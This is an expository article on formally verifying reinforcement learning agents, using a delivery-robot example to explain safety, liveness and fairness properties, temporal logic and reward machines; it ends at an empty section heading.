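# Formal verification of reinforcement learning agents: safety, liveness, reward machines and compositional proof

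## Learned agents, their environments and what verification asks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to determine whether a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Engineers first applied it to computer hardware and software. In the early 1980s Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson, and separately Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis, introduced model checking, in which an algorithm explores every possible behaviour of a finite model and either confirms that the requirement holds or returns a behaviour that breaks it. Researchers now try to apply formal verification to controllers that are learned rather than written by hand.

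Learned agents are harder to check than models such as image classifiers, because an agent's actions determine which situations it meets next. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that small errors can compound over a long run, so an agent may still reach an unsafe state even if each of its decisions passes a robustness check.

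### States, actions and rewards

At each step, the agent chooses an action, the environment moves from its current state to the next, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The usual model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) defines an MDP by a set of states with an initial state, a set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probabilities of the possible next states for each state and available action. In the paper's example, a robot moves over a grid of six squares. On one square, the action "east" moves it east with probability 0.6 and leaves it where it is with probability 0.4. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and the action, not on how the robot reached that square.

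The rule by which the agent chooses actions is its policy, written $\pi$. A policy may be deterministic or may randomise, and it may look only at the current state or also keep a memory of what came before. In modern systems it is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected discounted reward, which Shao (2026), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, defines in a form that reduces, for a constant discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, to

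$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big].$$

Here $r$ is the reward for moving from state $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ by action $a_t$. Discounting keeps the infinite sum finite when rewards are bounded. It also gives later rewards less weight, so events far in the future barely affect the score. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value, and one 1,000 steps ahead for about 0.004%.

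### A delivery robot

A robot carries parcels around one floor of an office. The floor has an open stairwell and two desks, A and B, whose occupants send requests. A state records the robot's square, which desks have an open request, and whether the robot has just handed over a parcel. On a floor of 30 squares, that makes at most 30 × 4 × 2 = 240 states. Requests arrive at random, and the robot's wheels sometimes slip. On the landing beside the stairwell, each forward move has a one-in-a-thousand chance of sending the robot down the stairs. The robot can avoid the landing by taking a longer corridor to the same desks.

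The office manager has three requirements. The robot must never enter the stairwell. It must deliver again and again, so that no delivery is ever the last. And it must neglect neither desk: a desk that keeps sending requests must keep receiving parcels. (These are, loosely, a safety, a liveness and a fairness requirement.)

All three refer to stairs, desks and requests, while a state is a bundle of coordinates and flags. The labelling function connects the two by mapping each state to the set of named facts that hold there, such as "at desk A", "on the stairs" or "request from B". A run of the robot is an infinite sequence of states, and applying the labelling function to each state in turn gives the run's trace. A trace might begin {request from A}, {request from A, request from B}, {at desk A, delivery, request from B}, {request from B}. A specification is an exact statement of which traces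 are acceptable. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) works through a similar building, where a robot has to visit two offices infinitely often, keep out of a conference room while it is occupied, and visit the break room at least once. In both buildings, only the labels determine whether a run is acceptable, so two runs through different squares with the same trace get the same verdict. If the labels are wrong, a valid proof about them can be useless.

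### From a policy to a Markov chain

An MDP leaves the choice of action open. Once the policy is fixed, only chance remains, and the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$P_\pi(s, s') = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s, a, s').$$

Suppose that on the landing the policy goes forward half the time and turns back half the time. Going forward leads to the stairs with probability 0.001 and turning back never does, so the robot goes from the landing to the stairs with probability 0.0005. Calculating this probability for every pair of states gives the induced Markov chain, which moves between states with fixed probabilities and has no choices left in it. If the policy has memory, the chain's states must also record the memory's contents. The chain stays finite as long as the memory is finite. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025) notes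 that finite memory is enough for any requirement in linear temporal logic, a common formal language for behaviour over time.

A single infinite run typically has probability zero, so verification assigns probabilities to sets of runs. The set of all infinite runs with a given finite beginning has probability equal to the product of the probabilities of the steps in that beginning. *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies, 2015) uses a standard result, Carathéodory's theorem, to extend these values uniquely to every set of runs one would reasonably ask about. The verification question then concerns one number, the satisfaction probability $\Pr^\pi(\text{trace} \in \varphi)$, which is the probability that an infinite run of the chain has a trace accepted by the specification $\varphi$.

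Each crossing of the landing is 99.9% safe, so a policy that crosses it on every delivery has probability $0.999^n$ of still being upstairs after $n$ crossings. That is 37% after 1,000 crossings and less than 0.005% after 10,000. The probability tends to zero as $n$ grows, so the policy satisfies the stairwell requirement with probability 0. It also fails the second requirement, because a robot that has fallen down the stairs makes no more deliveries. A policy that always takes the corridor satisfies the stairwell requirement with probability 1. A policy that crosses the landing once, on the way from its charging station, and never again satisfies it with probability 0.999.

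### Every run, probability 1, probability at least p

Sproston (2026), in *Probabilistic Timed Automata with Multiple Sure and Threshold Objectives*, distinguishes a sure objective, which every run of the policy must meet, from a threshold objective, which the runs must meet with at least a stated probability. Even the extreme threshold, probability 1, is weaker than a sure objective. If the robot must eventually leave the earlier grid square, where "east" works with probability 0.6, one possible run has every attempt fail and the robot stay forever, so the sure objective is not met. But the probability of $n$ failures in a row is $0.4^n$, which tends to zero as $n$ grows, so the robot leaves with probability 1. Requiring success on every run therefore means treating chance as an adversary that may always pick the worst outcome.

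Never entering the stairwell on any run is equivalent to never entering it with probability 1. Any run that enters the stairwell does so after finitely many steps, and that finite beginning has a positive probability, so if a fall is possible, the satisfaction probability is below 1. *Limit Synchronization in Markov Decision Processes* (2013) states this as a known result for safety objectives in general. The distinction does matter for "deliver again and again", because the wheels could in principle slip at every step. Requiring endless deliveries on every run would rule out any robot whose wheels can slip this way, however well it drives.

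Thresholds below 1 have a different drawback. Chatterjee and colleagues observe that the right value can be hard to choose because models are simplified and imprecise. If the true rate of slipping on the landing is 0.002 rather than 0.001, the policy that crosses once drops from 0.999 to 0.998 and no longer meets a requirement of "at least 0.999". The corridor policy is unaffected. On a finite chain, whether something happens with probability 1 depends only on which moves are possible, not on how likely they are. A requirement can also combine the readings, for instance that no run at all enters the stairwell and that deliveries continue with probability at least 0.99. Sproston gives algorithms for several such combinations in systems with clocks.

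### Training, testing, verifying and synthesising

Training adjusts the policy using only the reward. Testing runs the fixed policy for a limited number of episodes of limited length and usually reports the average reward. Falsification is a more targeted test that searches for a run that violates the specification. It is good at finding faults, but as Manganaris and colleagues stress, finding none does not guarantee that the policy meets the specification.

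Verification takes a finished policy, a model of the environment and a specification, and aims at a proof or a counterexample. The word is also used more broadly. For Kwiatkowska and colleagues, verifying an MDP means showing that the specification holds under every possible policy. The office would fail that check because some policy drives down the stairs, but we would learn nothing from this about the robot the manager bought. Verifying a trained policy concerns only the chain that policy induces. Marzari and colleagues define this for requirements in temporal logic and report a violation if even one trajectory breaks the formula, which is the every-run reading. They also describe a step-wise check that needs less computation and no model of the environment. It determines whether the network can ever choose a particular action on a given set of inputs, for example "forward" on any noisy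 sensor reading with an obstacle dead ahead. The tools for this are the most mature in the field. But all three of the manager's requirements are about whole runs, so a step-wise check could establish them only with an added argument about what the environment does next.

Synthesis starts from the model and the specification, rather than from a given policy. It produces either a policy that is correct by construction or, as *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) puts it, evidence that no such policy exists. For the 240-state office, this computation is routine and would return the corridor route. But synthesis can be far harder than verification. When the agent sees only part of the state, no algorithm can decide in general whether some policy reaches a goal with at least a given probability, a result that Chatterjee and colleagues cite. If a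 policy with finite memory is given, its probability of reaching the goal can be calculated by standard methods on a finite chain.

Verification and synthesis both work on a model of the building. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues state explicitly that a provable guarantee applies to the model and not to the system itself.

### Soundness and completeness

A verification tool can answer "holds", "violated" or "unknown" for a given property. The tool is sound if the property is true whenever the answer is "holds". In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), a method is complete if it recognises every true property as true. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses a stricter definition, in which a complete method never returns "unknown" and is right whenever it returns "violated". Neither soundness nor completeness is enough to make a tool useful, since a tool that always answers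 "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "holds" is complete by the first definition.

Many practical tools are sound but incomplete because they replace the exact set of states the agent can reach with a larger set that is easier to compute. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026), for example, encloses the reachable states in boxes and carries the boxes forward step by step. If no box touches a forbidden region, no real run does either, so the agent is proved safe. If a box does touch one, the alarm may be false, because the overlap may contain only states the agent can't reach. In the stairwell example, a false alarm is the less harmful error because it only wastes an engineer's time, while a false proof could lead to a fall that damages the robot or injures someone below.

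### Why test scores leave all three requirements open

Suppose each delivery earns 1 point, and a fall loses 20 points and ends the episode. In 500 steps the robot can make 44 deliveries if it crosses the landing once for each, or 40 if it uses the corridor. About 4% of the landing episodes end in a fall. After the penalty and the lost deliveries, the landing policy still averages about 42 points, against 40 for the corridor, even though it is certain to fall down the stairs eventually.

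A larger penalty would reverse the ranking, but it would not help with failures too rare to appear in the test. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) note in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that confidence in a failure rate below $\epsilon$ requires at least $1/\epsilon$ random episodes. They trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling, and the typical agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Such an agent has a 99% chance of completing a 1,000-episode test without falling. Their method uses the failures of earlier, weaker versions of the agent to learn where failure is likely, and it needed a median of 33 episodes to find a fall. However, it depends on the final agent failing in ways related to its predecessors, and finding no failures would not prove that there are none.

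Even when the reward fully captures the safety requirement, a near-maximal score does not prove that a policy is safe. König and colleagues examined decision-tree policies for CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, where the reward covers the whole safety constraint. None of the policies with a near-maximal score could be verified safe for 200 steps, and one could be verified for only 27. Their method can raise false alarms, so some of these policies may still be safe.

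Testing cannot show that a robot will "deliver again and again", because every test stops. A robot that has made 40 deliveries in 500 steps may go on forever or may get stuck behind a door at step 501, and the test record is the same in both cases. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a hand-built driverless car that could get stuck at a sharp turn. Its steering was limited at low speed, and a safety system braked whenever it strayed too far from its path and too near an obstacle. On the turn, braking tightened the steering limit, which made the car stray further. Tests without that turn would not have revealed the fault.

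The average score doesn't show the manager how deliveries are split between the two desks. Forty deliveries are worth 40 points whether each desk received 20 parcels or desk A received all of them, and if A is closer to the mailroom, a robot that ignores B will score higher. A full log in which B waits for 500 steps is a reason to worry, but it does not prove neglect, because the parcel could arrive at the next step.

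## Safety, liveness and fairness requirements

Staying out of the stairwell requires that an event never happen, while delivering repeatedly requires that an event keep happening. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, called the first kind of requirement a safety property, meaning that something will not happen, and the second a liveness property, meaning that something must happen. For a program with correct input, "it does not stop with a wrong answer" is a safety property and "it stops" is a liveness property. A program that runs forever without producing an answer satisfies the first but not the second.

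Lamport separated the two because they need different proofs. A safety proof uses an invariant, which is a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves. Lamport used one to prove that, of two processes sharing a buffer, the first never writes to it when it is full and the second never reads from it when it is empty. "The robot is neither on the landing nor on the stairs" is an invariant of the policy that always takes the corridor, but it does not show that the robot ever reaches a desk. For liveness, Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, describe an induction on some function of the state that measures how far off the good event still is. The number of squares left to the desk would do, since it cannot go on shrinking forever. (Wheels that slip complicate this, because the distance then shrinks only on average.)

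### The formal definitions

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, turned Lamport's description into mathematics. Their definitions concern sequences of program states, but they work equally well for traces. Let $\Sigma$ be the set of possible labels, where a label is the set of facts that hold in one state. $\Sigma^*$ is the set of finite sequences of labels, $\Sigma^\omega$ is the set of infinite traces, and a property $P$ is any subset of $\Sigma^\omega$. For a trace $w$, let $w_{<i}$ be its first $i$ labels. Then $P$ is a safety property if

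$$\forall w \notin P\;\; \exists i\;\; \forall \beta \in \Sigma^\omega:\; w_{<i}\,\beta \notin P.$$

In words, every trace that violates $P$ has a bad prefix, a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. $P$ is a liveness property if

$$\forall \alpha \in \Sigma^*\;\; \exists \beta \in \Sigma^\omega:\; \alpha\beta \in P,$$

so that every finite beginning has some continuation that meets the requirement. A log of 500 steps without a delivery could continue with deliveries forever, and so could a log of 500,000.

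The continuation $\beta$ can be any sequence of labels, including sequences that are impossible in the building. "Deliver again and again" is therefore a liveness property, even though a robot that has fallen down the stairs will never deliver anything. The log of the fall shows that the requirement is violated only when combined with a model of the building.

Alpern and Schneider point out that the bad event a safety property rules out always happens at an identifiable moment, while the good thing a liveness property requires may be an infinite collection of events, such as endless deliveries. Two safety properties joined by "and" make another safety property, but two liveness properties may not make a liveness property. For example, "the robot eventually parks at desk A forever" and "the robot eventually parks at desk B forever" are both liveness properties, but no trace satisfies both.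 Gordon Plotkin, whose topological view of the subject underlies Alpern and Schneider's proofs, disliked the definition of liveness for this reason.

### Every property is a safety property and a liveness property combined

Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. Suppose the robot must deliver a parcel to desk A and must keep off the stairs until it has done so. It can fail by going onto the stairs first, which we can detect after finitely many steps. It can also fail by circling in the corridor forever, which we can't detect after any finite number of steps. The requirement combines a safety property, "no stairs before the first delivery to A", with a liveness property, "A eventually gets a delivery".

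Alpern and Schneider proved that every property splits in this way. Given $P$, let $S$ contain every trace whose finite beginnings can all be extended to traces in $P$. $S$ is a safety property, because a trace outside it has some beginning that cannot be extended into $P$, and every other trace with that beginning is outside $S$ too. Now let $L$ contain all of $P$ and everything outside $S$. To see that $L$ is a liveness property, take any finite beginning. If it can be extended to a trace in $P$, that trace is in $L$. If it cannot, all its continuations lie outside $S$, and so they are in $L$ as well. Finally, $P$ lies inside $S$, so the traces that belong to both $S$ and $L$ are exactly those in $P$:

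$$S \cap L = S \cap \big(P \cup (\Sigma^\omega \setminus S)\big) = P.$$

The theorem holds for any set of traces, even one that is hard to describe. Alpern and Schneider (1987) later applied the split to Büchi automata, which are finite automata that read infinite traces.

A second theorem in the 1985 paper is that every property is also the intersection of two liveness properties, provided there are at least two possible labels. For example, consider the requirements "never on the stairs, or eventually charging forever" and "never on the stairs, or eventually away from the charger forever". No finite log can refute either one. But a robot cannot end up both charging forever and away from the charger forever, so together they forbid the stairs, and a log with one step onto the stairs is enough to show a violation. A list of requirements may therefore impose a safety property even when every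 item on it is a liveness property.

### Linear temporal logic

English is poorly suited to stating such requirements, since "the robot always delivers eventually" could mean one delivery or infinitely many. In 1977 Amir Pnueli proposed temporal logic as a language for describing programs that keep interacting with their surroundings. Its linear version, linear temporal logic (LTL), describes single traces. A formula combines facts such as "stairs" using "not" ($\neg$), "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$), "if … then" ($\rightarrow$) and operators that refer to later positions in the trace.

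| Formula | Reading | True at position $i$ when |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathbf{X}\varphi$ | next | $\varphi$ is true at position $i+1$ |
| $\mathbf{F}\varphi$ | eventually | $\varphi$ is true at some position $j \ge i$ |
| $\mathbf{G}\varphi$ | always | $\varphi$ is true at every position $j \ge i$ |
| $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi$ | until | $\psi$ is true at some $j \ge i$, and $\varphi$ at every position from $i$ up to but not including $j$ |
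| $\varphi\,\mathbf{W}\,\psi$ | weak until | $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi$ is true, or $\varphi$ is true forever |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0. Two combinations of operators are especially important for infinite runs. $\mathbf{GF}\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true infinitely often, since every position has a later one where $\varphi$ is true. $\mathbf{FG}\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true forever from some position on.

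Let $r_A$ stand for "request from A" and $d_A$ for "at desk A and delivery", and likewise for B. The manager's three requirements become

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{stairs}$$

$$\mathbf{GF}\,\text{delivery}$$

$$(\mathbf{GF}\,r_A \rightarrow \mathbf{GF}\,d_A)\;\wedge\;(\mathbf{GF}\,r_B \rightarrow \mathbf{GF}\,d_B).$$

The requirement for the first delivery to desk A is $\neg\text{stairs}\;\mathbf{U}\;d_A$. It splits into the safety property $\neg\text{stairs}\;\mathbf{W}\;d_A$ and the liveness property $\mathbf{F}\,d_A$. None of these formulas contains a probability, so any threshold on the satisfaction probability must be stated separately.

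### Deadlines, idle robots and unlucky runs

The manager might want every request from B answered within ten steps. This is a safety property, although engineers call it bounded liveness. If $\mathbf{F}^{\le 10} d_B$ abbreviates "$d_B$ now or at one of the next ten positions", the requirement is $\mathbf{G}(r_B \rightarrow \mathbf{F}^{\le 10} d_B)$, and a request followed by ten more steps without a parcel is a bad prefix. Without the deadline, the requirement becomes $\mathbf{G}(r_B \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,d_B)$, which no finite observation can refute.

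No finite observation can show that a robot has violated a liveness property, because the required event could still happen later. Lamport (2025), in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, concedes that liveness is useless in theory, since a program that eventually stops might take a billion years, but he defends proving it on practical grounds. Proving that a program eventually stops is easier than proving that it stops in time, and a program that never stops cannot stop in time. Working out why it must stop also helps an engineer judge how long it will take.

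Random failures are another reason to keep the version without a deadline. Suppose the last move to desk B fails with probability 0.4 at each attempt. Even a robot already waiting beside the desk with a parcel fails ten times in a row with probability $0.4^{10}$, or about once in 9,500 requests. In an endless run with infinitely many requests, such a streak occurs with probability 1. The requirement "always within ten steps" therefore has satisfaction probability 0, while "always eventually" can have probability 1. A deadline makes sense here only over a limited period. Over 1,000 requests, this robot would meet every deadline with probability about 90%.

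A robot that never leaves its charger satisfies the safety property $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{stairs}$ on every run, so a verifier that checks only this formula will approve it. Manna and Pnueli give the classic case, a specification that prohibits two processes from using a shared resource at the same time but omits the requirement that a process which requests the resource eventually gets it. A system in which no process ever gets the resource meets this specification. They suggest using the classes of properties as a checklist to see whether the specification is missing a property from any class. Lamport adds that a mistake in the model can have the same effect. If the model accidentally omits the robot's moves, nearly every safety proof succeeds, and checking a liveness property that should hold is a good way to detect the mistake.

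A requirement $P$ can also hold with probability 1 and still fail on some run, as with the earlier requirement that the robot eventually leave its grid square. The decomposition theorem splits $P$ into a safety part $S$ and a liveness part. Any run that fails $P$ must violate the liveness part, because $S$ also holds with probability 1, and a safety property that holds with probability 1 in an MDP holds on every run.

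### Infinitely often and eventually forever

Liveness is a very broad class that includes both "visit desk A once" and "visit desk A infinitely often", which are quite different to check. Manna and Pnueli proposed a finer classification, based on how many of a trace's finite beginnings must belong to a given set of "good" finite sequences. A safety property requires all of them to belong, a guarantee property at least one, a recurrence property infinitely many, and a persistence property all but finitely many. Combining safety and guarantee properties with "and", "or" and "not" gives the larger class of obligation properties, and combining recurrence and persistence properties in the same way gives the larger class of reactivity properties.

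The documentation of Spot, a software library for temporal logic, applies this classification to 55 formula patterns that Dwyer and colleagues published in 1998. The last column of the table counts each pattern under the most specific class that fits.

| Class | Typical formula | Example for the robot | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | $\mathbf{G}p$ | never enter the stairwell | 37 |
| Guarantee | $\mathbf{F}p$ | visit desk A at least once | 1 |
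| Obligation | $\mathbf{F}p \rightarrow \mathbf{F}q$ | if an alarm ever sounds, visit the charger at least once | 2 |
| Recurrence | $\mathbf{GF}p$ | deliver again and again | 12 |
| Persistence | $\mathbf{FG}p$ | end up parked at the charger for good | 1 |
| Reactivity | $\mathbf{GF}p \rightarrow \mathbf{GF}q$ | do not neglect a desk that keeps sending requests | 2 |

Two thirds of these patterns are safety properties, though this count doesn't show how often engineers use each pattern.

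Every safety or guarantee property is an obligation property, every obligation property is both a recurrence and a persistence property, and the reactivity class contains all the others. Negating a safety property gives a guarantee property, and negating a recurrence property gives a persistence property, and vice versa. A finite log can refute a safety property or confirm a guarantee property, but it can neither refute nor confirm $\mathbf{GF}\,\text{delivery}$.

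This classification does not match the division into safety and liveness. For example, $\neg\text{stairs}\;\mathbf{U}\;d_A$ is a guarantee property, since a finite log that ends with the delivery can confirm it. It is not a liveness property, however, because a fall before the delivery refutes it. Manna and Pnueli also strengthened the decomposition theorem by showing that the liveness part of a property in any non-safety class can be chosen from that same class.

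### Unconditional, strong and weak fairness

Fairness entered computer science through programs with more processes than processors. A scheduler that always picks the same process starves the others. Lamport recounts that some people wanted fairness to mean a fair share of processor time, but that it came to mean only that no process should starve, with no limit on how long it may wait. Let $r$ mean that somebody requests a service and $d$ that they get it. Fairness then comes in three strengths:

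- Unconditional fairness, $\mathbf{GF}\,d$: the service happens infinitely often, whether or not anybody requests it.
- Strong fairness, $\mathbf{GF}\,r \rightarrow \mathbf{GF}\,d$: if requests occur infinitely often, so does the service.
- Weak fairness, $\mathbf{FG}\,r \rightarrow \mathbf{GF}\,d$: if from some point on there is always an open request, the service happens infinitely often.

Unconditional fairness implies strong fairness, which implies weak fairness. Lamport defines the weak and strong forms for the actions of a program, with $r$ meaning that the action is possible and $d$ that the program takes it. He illustrates the difference with a lock that only one process can hold at a time. A waiting process can take the lock only while it is free. If other processes keep taking and releasing it, the lock is repeatedly free but never stays free, so weak fairness allows the process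 to wait forever, whereas strong fairness requires that it eventually get the lock.

In the office, a request stays open until the robot answers it. If B asks again after its last parcel, that request stays open forever, so weak and strong fairness are equivalent. They differ if the occupants withdraw a request after 20 steps and send a new one later. B then asks infinitely often, but no request stays open forever, so the robot could ignore B forever under weak fairness. The manager's third requirement needs strong fairness. Manna and Pnueli classify that requirement as a reactivity property. A list of such implications also defines Streett acceptance, one of the rules by which an automaton can accept infinite traces.

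"Every request is eventually answered", $\mathbf{G}(r_B \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,d_B)$, is slightly stronger than strong fairness. The two formulas differ only on runs in which B's requests stop for good. On those runs strong fairness requires nothing, while the stronger formula requires a parcel at or after B's last request.

First come, first served is not a fairness property under either pair of definitions, although most people would consider it the fairest rule. Alpern and Schneider list it as a safety property, because serving a later request before an earlier one is a bad event that happens at a definite time. Lamport excludes it because it rules out finite behaviours that the program would otherwise allow, whereas fairness should restrict only what happens over an infinite run.

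### Fairness assumed and fairness required

Strong fairness can be an assumption about the environment or a requirement on the agent. Suppose the corridor has an automatic door. A proof that the robot keeps delivering may need to assume that if the robot signals the door infinitely often, the door opens infinitely often. This is strong fairness of the environment. "If B keeps asking, B keeps receiving" is strong fairness of the agent, which must be proved. The full claim has the form "assumption $\rightarrow$ requirement", so it is true of any run that breaks the assumption. For example, it remains true if the door jams and deliveries stop while the robot keeps signalling.

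Lamport noted in 1977 that a proof of liveness must exclude executions in which the same process always moves, while a proof of safety can include them. But an assumption that excludes too much can hide a fault. In his 2025 book, he describes two processes that each raise a flag and then wait until the other's flag is down. If both raise their flags before either checks, they wait forever. If we assume that whenever a process is able to move, it eventually does, then the first process must move again after raising its flag while the second's is down. If the second process raised its flag before that move, the first could never move again, so the assumption rules out the second process raising its flag then. The mathematical model therefore excludes the deadlock, even though the program can still reach it.

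Lamport's safeguard is machine closure, which requires that every finite behaviour the program allows can continue into an infinite one that also satisfies the fairness assumption. The assumption in the example violates this condition, but weak fairness satisfies it because it requires a process to move only if the process remains able to.

In an MDP, transition probabilities can largely replace an explicit fairness assumption. If the door opens with probability 0.1 each time the robot signals, then infinitely many signals lead to infinitely many openings with probability 1. This still depends on an assumption, now built into the transition function, that the door's probability of opening never falls to zero.

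### Fairness between people

Temporal fairness and equal treatment do not imply each other. A robot that brings desk B one parcel for every 99 it brings to desk A satisfies strong fairness for both desks, although it treats them unequally. A robot that never moves treats the desks equally, since neither gets a parcel, but it does not satisfy temporal fairness.

*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) studies equal treatment when an agent makes a sequence of decisions. It compares two plans for sending 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. The first ships 20,000 a month, to country A for two months and then to country B. The second ships 10,000 a month to each. Both countries end up with 40,000 doses, but under the first plan B waits two months while A is already vaccinating. Whether the first plan is fair therefore depends on when it is assessed.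 The paper's definitions use a function $U$ that maps the history $\tau_t$ of the first $t$ steps to a list of how well each person has done so far. Long-term fairness depends only on the final list. Periodic fairness depends on the sequence $U(\tau_p), U(\tau_{2p}), \dots$ at intervals of $p$ steps, and anytime fairness depends on the list after every step. In bounded fairness, a chosen condition, such as the delivery of another million doses, determines when to assess the list.

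All of these need memory. Suppose the robot is in the mailroom and both desks have open requests. If one desk received the last ten parcels, the other should receive the next. The office's 240 states do not record who received what, so a policy that uses only the current state cannot take past deliveries into account.

Temporal fairness can also need memory, but less of it. A policy without memory or randomness makes the same choice every time the robot is in the mailroom with both requests open. If it chooses A, and A always has a new request by the time the robot returns, B is never served. The robot can avoid this by remembering which desk it served last and alternating. Tossing a fair coin also works, with probability 1. Each desk's share then tends to one half, but with probability 1 the gap between the totals eventually exceeds any fixed bound.

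Alamdari and colleagues tested learners with different kinds of memory in a simulated shop that bakes one doughnut per step for five customers. Their own method keeps running totals. After each real step, it also works out what the same step would have led to under other totals, which gives the learner more experience per step. This method scored higher than the other learners on a measure that rewards even distribution. The score is an average over runs, so one customer could still go short in some runs even when the score is high.

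They also show that a finite memory is enough to compute $U$ exactly when $U$ takes only finitely many values and, for each value, a finite automaton can recognise the histories that lead to it. Running totals over an endless run fail this test because they grow without limit, although a short run may produce few enough totals to store. The rule "Neither desk is ever more than three parcels ahead" passes because the memory needs only eight values, one for each lead from −3 to 3 and one to record that the robot has broken the rule.

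## Automata and reward machines as specifications

The eight-value memory for "neither desk is ever more than three parcels ahead" is a finite automaton. A deterministic finite automaton has a finite set of states $Q$, an initial state $q_0$, a transition function $\delta: Q \times \Sigma \to Q$ and a set $F$ of accepting states. It reads a trace one label at a time, moving from $q$ to $\delta(q,\sigma)$ on label $\sigma$, and accepts a finite trace if it ends in an accepting state. In the example, every state is accepting except the one that records a broken rule, and every transition from that state leads back to it.

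An automaton of this kind gives only a yes-or-no output, but a reinforcement learning agent learns from numerical rewards. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced reward machines, which read labels in the same way but output rewards.

### A reward machine for one delivery

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, later tidied the definition. Their simple reward machine consists of a finite set $U$ of states, an initial state $u_0$, a set $T$ of terminal states outside $U$, and two functions:

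$$\delta_u: U \times \Sigma \to U \cup T, \qquad \delta_r: U \times \Sigma \to \mathbb{R}.$$

In state $u$, on label $\sigma$, the machine moves to $\delta_u(u,\sigma)$ and outputs the reward $\delta_r(u,\sigma)$. The general version outputs a reward function of the environment's state, action and next state instead of a single number, so an ordinary reward function is a machine with one state.

Suppose the robot must collect a parcel at desk A, deliver it to desk B and never touch the stairs. It picks up the parcel when it reaches A and hands it over when it reaches B. It occupies one square at a time, so at most one of the facts "stairs", "at desk A" and "at desk B" holds. Each cell of the table gives the reward machine's next state and the reward.

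| Current state | Stairs | At desk A | At desk B | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ (nothing collected) | failed, 0 | $u_1$, 0 | $u_0$, 0 | $u_0$, 0 |
| $u_1$ (carrying the parcel) | failed, 0 | $u_1$, 0 | done, 1 | $u_1$, 0 |

The states "done" and "failed" are terminal. A robot that visits B, then A, then B again receives rewards of 0, 0 and 1. Because the episode ends at "done", a later fall doesn't affect the reward, and "never" applies only up to the delivery. If $a$ means "at desk A" and $b$ means "at desk B", the machine gives a reward of 1 exactly when the trace satisfies the guarantee property $\neg\text{stairs}\;\mathbf{U}\;(a \wedge (\neg\text{stairs}\;\mathbf{U}\;b))$. For a task that never ends, the transition at desk B would lead back to $u_0$ instead, still with reward 1.

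Engineers can write a reward machine by hand or translate it from a formula. Some systems learn the machine from data, though noisy labels make this harder, and some split it among several agents.

### The product MDP

The same move onto desk B's square earns 1 if the robot has already been to A, and 0 if it has not. The office's 240 states do not record this, so no reward function $r(s,a,s')$ can express the task. Running the environment and the machine side by side solves the problem. The combined system is the product MDP, and its states are pairs $(s,u)$ of an environment state and a machine state. One step works as follows:

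1. In the pair $(s,u)$, the robot chooses an action $a$, which may depend on both parts of the pair.
2. The environment moves to $s'$ with probability $P(s,a,s')$.
3. The labelling function $L$ maps $s'$ to the label $L(s')$.
4. The machine moves to $u' = \delta_u(u, L(s'))$ and pays $\delta_r(u, L(s'))$.

The transition probabilities of the product are therefore

$$P^{\times}\big((s,u),a,(s',u')\big) = \begin{cases} P(s,a,s') & \text{if } u' = \delta_u(u,L(s')),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

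Arriving at desk B from $(s,u_0)$ and from $(s,u_1)$ are now different transitions, so they can have different rewards. The reward depends only on the current pair and the next environment state, as in any MDP, so every MDP algorithm applies. A policy has the same expected discounted reward in the product as it does with the environment and the machine running separately. With 240 environment states and four machine states, the product has at most 240 × 4 = 960 states.

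A policy for the product can head for A in $u_0$ and for B in $u_1$ from the same corridor square. *Omega-Regular Decision Processes* (2023) notes that, for discounted rewards, the best policies in the product need only the current pair of environment state and machine state. Such a policy is a finite-memory policy in the original environment, with the machine as its memory. The robot must keep the machine running after training because its choices depend on the machine's state.

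Hiding that state makes the rewards look random to the learner. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, trained agents for 1,000 episodes to visit four letters on a grid in order. Agents that could see how far the task had progressed learned to succeed every time, even without extra rewards for intermediate steps, while agents that could not see this never learned the task reliably.

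The product also helps with verification, because it turns a requirement about the order of events into a question about which states are reached. Once the policy is fixed, the product is a Markov chain, and the probability of satisfying the delivery formula equals the probability of reaching a pair whose second part is "done". A robot that crosses the landing once on its way to A and once on its way to B, and otherwise always arrives, satisfies the formula with probability $0.999^2$, or about 0.998.

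### Q-learning for reward machines

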